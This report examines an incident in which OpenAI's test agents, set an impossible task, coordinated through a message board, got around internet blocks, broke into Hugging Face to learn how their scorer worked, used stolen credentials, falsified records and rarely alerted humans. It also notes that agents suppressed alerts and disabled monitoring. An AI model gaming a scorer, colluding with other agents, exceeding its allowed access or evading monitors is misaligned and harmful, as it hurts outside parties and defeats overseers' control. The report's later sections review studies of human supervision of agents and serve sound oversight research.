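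### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The agents mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI scored the test. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would show them how to fool this check. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

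Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely and found the two motives hard to tell apart.

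OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. Either way, the agents were gaming the scorer, and neither account describes them seeking power for its own sake. The difference affects prevention because keeping solutions off the internet would remove one reason for the attack but would not deter an agent trying to learn how the scorer worked.

Many agents also helped the others to their own disadvantage. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results might help the rest cheat. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and it believes this habit carried over to the message board. A propensity test that places a single agent in a tempting situation would miss this kind of behaviour.

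OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and that cheating became more common during the training runs that produced the research model. In the July test, agents were more likely to use the message board when their task was harder and when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Persistence makes agents useful for long tasks, but it also gave these agents more time to look for improper ways to complete the task.

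### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Most of the agents treated a break-in at another company as acceptable, but some recognised ethical limits and sometimes kept to them. One agent looked at what another was doing to Hugging Face, judged it malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the message board about emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be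 manipulating a real person.

In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human to what the other agents were doing, and none of those agents did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. A few posted their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

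### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these chances as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI's account supports this.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages during training and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team observed some of it |
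| June 27 | Set off a security alarm during an ExploitGym run | Staff on call traced the cause and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws it knew about |
| July 7 | Began new ExploitGym runs | OpenAI had approved the restart |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access |
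| July 19–20 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alarm led OpenAI to link its agents to Hugging Face and stop the runs |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, largely with the help of its own AI. KQED reports that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it knew that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but not whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

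OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only because it was investigating a later alarm, on July 19, about its own research systems. At first nobody connected the alarm with Hugging Face. Then OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in.

The attack had faded by then, although nobody at OpenAI had decided to end it. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. One of these agents mistook its loss of access for a service overload and decided to wait for the service to recover.

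### Which supervision might have helped

Neither investigation tested whether closer human supervision would have prevented the attack. We can still analyze four possible measures using the known facts, but the analysis relies on judgment and some invented numbers.

Having a person approve every action would have been impractical at this scale. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in four and a half days. At 30 seconds each, a reviewer would need 147 hours to read them, which a small team could manage in shifts, but the team could not have known in advance which agents to watch. If 20,000 agents had taken only 100 actions each, reviewing all two million would have required more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of work for one person. A reviewer might well have approved some of the early misbehaviour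 too, because it used a service that the agents had permission to use.

A checkpoint before any outside network access would have needed far less work, since the agents had no legitimate reason to go online and few requests would have been worth considering. But OpenAI had already tried to block internet access altogether, and the agents got around the block. An agent that can do that can also avoid a checkpoint in the same place. The checkpoint would have helped only with agents willing to ask permission, unless a separate system that the agents could not reach had enforced it.

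On June 27 the staff on call could have stopped the run, and on July 7 OpenAI could have refused to restart the tests. Both decisions resembled human checkpoints for a whole experiment, and both times people let the agents continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating or why it mattered, and human approval could not help much without those facts.

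Live monitoring has the best evidence. OpenAI reports that the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary tests, an automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers with its coding agent would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Hundreds of agents worked on the attack for days, so a monitor would have had many chances to catch it. The agents also seldom reasoned about hiding from people. When they did try to conceal something, it was mostly from the scorer and automatic security checks.

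These results come from OpenAI itself, which tested its monitors after it knew what to look for. An alarm is also not enough on its own, since the one on June 27 worked and the run continued. The lack of a rule for responding to alarms may have mattered more. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. This approach puts the burden on whoever wants the agents to continue, and it would probably have stopped the run in June.

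A channel for reporting faulty tasks would have addressed the problem earliest. Many agents had correctly worked out that their task was impossible, and if they had reported this, OpenAI could have removed the task. The channel would take little work to run, since a person would only need to read the reports. It is hard to predict whether agents would use it. The investigators counted how often agents considered reporting each other, but not how often they would have reported a broken task, which is much easier to admit. The agents were also trying to get a passing score, so they would still have had a reason to cheat if a report counted as a failure. The scoring would therefore need to give credit for reporting that a task was impossible when that was true.

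Instructions may have made as much difference as any of these measures. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often models compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI's customers get. This preliminary result suggests that the July agents were unusually dangerous partly because of how OpenAI had set them up.

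### Limits of the independent investigation

Wijk and colleagues had expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, spread over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. By the second visit, their transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a set that covered a little over 90%, which changed the findings considerably. For example, the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of their records.

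The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They caught Sol making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked samples by hand. The broad facts, such as the number of agents and messages, are therefore more reliable than the details about motives.

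OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would address seven questions about what the agents did and how they reasoned. These questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well it had handled the incident or how training had produced the behaviour. METR had earlier proposed that investigations of this kind also ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, but those questions were excluded too. The independent report provides good evidence about the agents' propensities but none that OpenAI supervised them properly.

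OpenAI could also redact anything not public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some details about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, but they stand by their findings.

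One objection to these terms is that a company should not choose the questions in an inquiry into its own accident. Outside complaints have focused more generally on what OpenAI has withheld. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted on the day of publication that OpenAI still had not disclosed some things. California's attorney general later complained that the company had not answered detailed questions about such incidents. OpenAI did give the investigators much more data than it had first offered. There would have been no outside account without its voluntary cooperation, which an investigator with legal powers would not have depended on.

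### OpenAI's response and California's lawsuit

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on July 25 and put its weights into restricted storage. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had been operating under reduced safeguards. It conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The company promises to isolate risky tests with several independent layers, so that one unknown flaw no longer lets a model escape, and to monitor a model's reasoning wherever it has access to tools. It also plans to train models to resist improper messages from other agents. People would decide whether to pause or restart an experiment, but they would not approve an agent's individual steps.

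The plan relies heavily on monitors, which agents may be able to interfere with. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), one of the state's points against OpenAI is that the company reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring while assuring the public that it kept the tests under strict control. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the flawed testing environment and the lack of proper oversight. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition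 law and that its testing is a public nuisance.

Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. These were not 80 separate cyberattacks, and the figure doesn't show how serious most of the incidents were.

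The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, but the order to change practices is likely to matter more than the penalties, since it could require some form of supervision at one company before any legislature requires it at all of them.

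OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He cited the company's efforts since the attack to understand and correct misaligned behaviour, and promised to keep working with the state (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also carries the statement). METR's review of four companies gives some support to the claim that the problem is general. But the reply does not address whether OpenAI should have stopped its tests after the June alarm.

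The evidence on whether the attack was foreseeable is mixed. OpenAI had seen agents communicate and escape their limits weeks earlier, which supports the claim that some further escape was foreseeable. But the agents used previously unknown flaws, and an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents had no precedent. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on either claim.

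## How people supervise agents at work

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test. Most agents instead work for a person who sets the task, can watch the work or stop it, and usually decides how closely to supervise. Developers have begun to publish data on how much supervision people choose.

In February 2026, Anthropic published the largest study of this kind, based on millions of interactions from two sources. The first was Claude Code, its coding agent, which provided complete sessions, though nearly all of them involved software. The second was its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. The API data covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic could examine only single actions because it could not reliably link them into sessions. To protect privacy, Claude did most of the classifying, and the researchers could not read the underlying conversations.

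### How long agents run between instructions

Anthropic divided Claude Code sessions into turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly as the number of users doubled.

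The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. It concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that people allow agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. As evidence, it cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, although it warns against comparing the two measures directly.

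The gap could also reflect users' good judgment. METR's figure is for a 50% success rate, so a user who stopped an agent well before that point might want work that succeeds more often.

These figures are now old, and the longest runs have become far longer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system as an experiment. The model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. This was a demonstration of what is possible, so it doesn't show how people normally work.

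### Why experienced users approve less and interrupt more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

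People who trust an agent more also interrupt it more often. A user with auto-approval on can stop a bad step only by interrupting, whereas a user who approves every step can refuse it when the agent proposes it and so has little need to interrupt. Anthropic therefore concludes that experienced users still supervise agents but have moved from approving steps to monitoring.

This is plausible, but the data allow other explanations. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The two rates are also averages over many people, so they can't show whether the users who turn on auto-approval are the same ones who interrupt. Some users may have stopped watching the agent.

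The most experienced users are also unusual. The auto-approval data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent would have left long before reaching 750 sessions.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction led to around ten actions by the agent.

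Experts in the subject left more to the agent. Each of their instructions led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices, and their sessions still went better. Sessions from users of intermediate skill or above ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. When a session ran into trouble, experts rescued it 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices.

The quality of supervision may therefore depend more on what the supervisor knows than on how many steps they approve. But the comparison is partly circular, because Claude judged each user's expertise from the conversation, including how precise the instructions were and whether the user corrected the agent or the reverse. A person who steered well would have looked like an expert. The study also leaves out sessions that ran without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity.

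### Agents that stop to ask

Both the user and the agent can pause the work. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it has some ability to detect its own uncertainty.

Such stops are useful because the user does not have to watch the agent constantly. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop in the wrong places. An agent may also continue without waiting for an answer, as the UK AI Security Institute found with GPT-6 Astra.

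### How many actions involve a person

Anthropic examined 998,481 randomly chosen actions from its API. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Both figures depend on Claude's reading of the surrounding text. When Anthropic's staff checked its classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, a conversation might contain a person's words only because the agent was analysing them. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. However, a customer may review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see.

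Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on tasks such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where tests can catch many mistakes, so the average level of involvement may not apply to medicine or finance, where checking a result can take as much expertise as producing it.

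The 0.8% figure helps estimate how often human checkpoints would interrupt an agent. A typical Claude Code session has four turns of ten actions each, or about 40 actions. If 0.8% of those were irreversible, requiring approval before each irreversible action would stop the agent about once every three sessions, while requiring approval for every action would stop it about 40 times per session. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two different groups of users.

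Checking only whether an action can be undone will also miss some harms. An agent can make a change that is easy to undo and then leave it in place, as the agent in the earlier example did when it renamed its own chat account.

### Anthropic's argument against approving every action

Anthropic argues from these results that a rule requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", since experienced users stop approving individual actions. It advises lawmakers to focus rules on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene, and advises developers to build tools that help people do this.

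Having to give 40 approvals in a session probably slows people down. The evidence about safety is weaker because the study records what people chose to do, not how much harm followed. Even if experienced users check agents less often than new users, this doesn't show that the checks are useless.

Anthropic's closest measure of results comes from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Less intervention did not prevent better work, but the models also improved over those months, and an agent can complete a task successfully without doing it safely.

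Anthropic also has a commercial interest in whether long-running agents must be supervised. It charges for Claude by the amount of text the model reads and writes, so an agent that keeps working brings in more revenue than one that waits for approval. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's developer account, which in June advised users to choose a job they would expect to take a week, turn on auto mode, "and check back in the morning". By November, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

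This means somebody else should repeat the study, which is difficult while only Anthropic has the data. The argument could still be right, and Anthropic published several facts that weaken its own case. The argument is only against requiring approval of every action, and nothing in the data counts against a checkpoint before the few actions that can't be undone.

### Research work inside OpenAI and Google

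OpenAI's researchers use agents more heavily than almost anyone, but the company reported in September 2026 that agents still needed "significant human steering" to succeed, especially on complex tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

As in METR's tests, the hours are human working time. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The figure covers only successes, so it doesn't show how often people intervened and the task still failed.

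In its November update, OpenAI measured the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents would have completed some of the remaining tasks with help.

Success varied greatly by task. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write the software that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

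The amount of work agents do has grown faster than people's ability to watch it. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day in October, up from 0.5 (in May, according to Infobae). By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16.

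At that rate, each researcher's agents work for about 46 hours a day. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day supervising them would have only about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Approving every step is therefore already impractical at OpenAI, and even monitoring must rely largely on other software.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that agents are automating some parts of AI research while people remain involved, but have not significantly sped up the research process as a whole. METR, by contrast, estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, though the two assessments cover different companies and models.

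Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Google monitors the model's reasoning and actions during a task and can stop the model if it goes beyond what the user intended. Agents are also rewriting critical Google software in a safer programming language, including an operating system core of more than 800,000 lines. Both automatic tools and people audit that code before Google uses it, according to StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon*. Human reviewers can therefore control whether the code goes into use without approving each step that produced it.

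### Company work and benchmark horizons

If agents can complete tasks that take many hours on METR's tests, it is surprising that they need so much help with shorter ones at OpenAI. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real work.

Naam compares the companies' internal data with time horizons he extrapolates from benchmark scores, both at an 80% success rate. In the internal data, agents reach 80% on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. The extrapolated horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, 41 times as long.

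The OpenAI figure looks reasonable. If the typical tasks in OpenAI's two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, fitting METR's formula to the October success rates of 46% and 35% gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The fit uses only two points, and the 80% figure lies far outside their range, but the result does not depend on Naam's adjustment.

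The benchmark side of the comparison is less certain because Naam had no measured horizons for the latest models. He estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In METR's data, the 80% horizon had doubled with roughly every five-point rise in the index. The longest 80% horizon Naam cites from METR itself is Claude Mythos Preview's 4 hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. The true gap is probably wider, since the companies' data include newer models, but part of Naam's ratio comes from extrapolation.

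Some of the gap was also expected. METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this and acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, both said so. Even if the full factor of ten applied, agents would still fall short by a factor of three or four. The features that Witkin took from METR's own list, such as automatic scoring and few penalties for mistakes, could explain some of the rest.

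A large gap may also close quickly if growth is exponential. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take less than two years at the rate METR calculated in January, one doubling every 131 days. Naam replies that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October, so the gap is widening. But five months is a short period, and if researchers gave agents harder work as the models improved, the agents' success rates would understate the progress.

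METR's assessment of Anthropic supports the opposite view of where AI research is heading. Mowshowitz, writing before Naam's essay, took it to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, AI might be less than a year from fully improving itself. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. The commentator Richard Hanania has since used Naam's chart, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, to argue against a critic who relied on exponential trends.

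Both findings could be right. Agents that often fail can still speed up a laboratory if its staff notice the failures quickly and the successes save a lot of time. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

Hong's test gives Naam some support from outside the AI companies, since even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. But the test measured the quality of the models' work, not how much harm they would do if nobody checked them.

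### Safety, quality or direction

People may intervene because an agent is about to do harm, because its work is poor, or because they need to tell it what they want. Only the first reason directly supports making supervision mandatory for safety. In the February study, Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. The most common causes are listed below, with the need each mainly suggests.

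| Cause | Share | Likely need |
|---|---|---|
| **Interruptions by people** | | |
| Supplying missing technical context or a correction | 32% | Direction or quality |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Mostly quality |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Direction |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% | Direction |
| The requirements changed | 5% | Direction |
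| **Stops by the agent** | | |
| Offering a choice of approaches | 35% | Direction |
| Gathering test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | Quality |
| Clarifying a vague request | 13% | Direction |
| Asking for missing credentials or access | 12% | Direction or safety |
| Asking for approval before acting | 11% | Direction or safety |

Giving direction is clearly a large part of supervising agents. It was also the part of research that OpenAI's staff had delegated least. Infobae reports that they credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although some who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. More capable models will not necessarily need less direction. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what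 its user wants.

The need for quality control is just as well supported. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Quality and safety overlap because the kind of mistake that is usually just a nuisance in a draft report could be a security flaw in the core of an operating system.

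None of the common causes is an agent about to do something dangerous, but this is weak evidence that supervision is unnecessary for safety, because dangerous actions are too rare to appear in a list of common causes. In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary use, the monitor flagged only 0.063% of GPT-6 Astra's runs. If the same share of Claude Code turns went seriously wrong, and experienced users interrupted every one, those cases would make up about one in 140 of their interruptions, though they could still be the most valuable ones.

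A person is most likely to prevent harm when the agent asks for access or approval, and these requests make up 23% of the stops that the agent initiates. Anthropic's categories don't show how often the person refused, or what the agent would have done with permission. To measure how much supervision improves safety, researchers would have to give similar tasks to agents with and without it and compare the damage. The companies' figures count only the interventions that people made.

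## Whether human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

A human checkpoint prevents harm only if the reviewer recognises a bad request and refuses it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, argues that people often can't do this. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face wrote it with Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society. They agree that agents need oversight during a run, because testers cannot list every possible sequence of actions in advance and a reader of the finished work will miss some errors. But they argue that developers build agents in ways that make people worse at overseeing them.

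### How agents wear down their supervisors

Reviewers miss mistakes partly because of how the approval process is designed. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. To judge a request properly, the user has to remember the earlier steps and foresee the later ones. After enough requests, many people stop paying close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without adequate checking.

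Somebody who hands tasks to an agent also gets less practice at them and, over time, becomes a poorer judge of the results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe this as "oversight degrades the overseer". A beginner who uses an agent from the start may never learn to judge the results at all.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour such summaries, even if no developer intends it, and later users will find it harder to notice what is missing.

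The paper's claims about design are better supported than its claims about lost skills. The evidence for lost skills comes partly from programmers' accounts of their own experience and from early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is very different from supervising an agent. A convincing test would follow the same supervisors for months and count the errors they catch.

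### What was known before agents

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to step in when it fails, so the operator faces the hardest cases with little practice. Bainbridge also cited vigilance studies in which even motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened.

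An approval gate avoids some of this by stopping the agent until a reviewer responds, but it doesn't remove automation bias. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. This is a problem for any rule that relies on making overseers aware of the bias, as the EU's AI Act partly does.

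In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green applied such findings to 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that the policies assumed people could provide oversight that they mostly cannot. Green also argued that such policies can do harm, because they make a faulty system look acceptable and let the agency and the vendor avoid blame. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The policies covered systems that give a single recommendation, such as a risk score. An agent that takes hundreds of steps is presumably harder to oversee.

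### Experiments with people reviewing agents

Experiments on agents themselves are few, recent and mostly small. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the one closest to a real checkpoint, in which 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the earlier steps show that the file came from the raw invoices.

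| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Giving reviewers better information more than halved the unsafe approvals, so their performance depends heavily on what the developer displays. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare,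 as they normally are at work.

Reviewers may also be unaware that they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the supplied checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

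Programming skill helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, which is some evidence that people don't learn to supervise agents simply by using them.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task in which the agent's code had failed its checks, and 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but if alertness fades after a single good result, it would be unlikely to last through a day of good results.

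Clearer displays don't necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve employees of a technology company then judged finished answers, half of them wrong. This setup is realistic, since *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes confirmation at the end of a task as the dominant practice. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary log and 37 of 48 with the new display. They also identified wrong answers faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary log.

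Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) similarly found that plausible plans led people to misplace their trust, in a larger experiment where 248 people used agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights. Approving a plan in advance is therefore a weak substitute for checking how the agent carries it out.

Oversight helps in some settings. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent, on websites designed to manipulate visitors. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing an agent helped people avoid the manipulation, though it narrowed their attention and increased their mental load.

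Everyday reviewers are probably less careful than people in a laboratory. Of 16 agent users questioned for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 read approval requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on auto-approval, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often user review prevented one.

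*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that users may repeatedly approve an agent's actions because of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. The growing use of auto-approval among experienced Claude Code users is therefore weak evidence that they trust the agent more.

None of this shows how reviewers perform after months in the job. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes in Hossain and colleagues' study and an hour in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* likewise notes that earlier research on Magentic-UI, the agent Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used, does not establish that frequent approvals still work over long periods or with many tasks.

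### A day with 500 requests

Suppose a company's agents send 500 requests for approval a day, and two of those requests are harmful. Reviewing each request carefully for two minutes would take nearly 17 hours, or about two people's full working day. The company could save time by skimming every request or reading only some of them.

| Approach | Review time | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
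| All 500 for 30 seconds each, catching half the harms | 4 hours 10 minutes | 1 |
| The 25 riskiest for 4 minutes each, catching 90% of the harms among them | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.56 |
| 25 chosen at random for 4 minutes each, catching 90% of the harms among them | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1.91 |

The second row shows the result if the 25 riskiest requests include 80% of the harms. The reviewer then catches 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all harms, which leaves 2 × 0.28 = 0.56 a day. A random selection would include only 5% of the harms, so the same reviewer would catch 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of all harms.

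Most of the remaining risk comes from the selection. Of the 0.56 harms that get through, the reviewer never sees 0.4 and misses 0.16. A perfect reviewer would reduce the total to 0.4, while a perfect selection would reduce it to 0.2. Reviewing the short list catches more harms than quickly reading everything only if the list includes more than about 56% of the harms.

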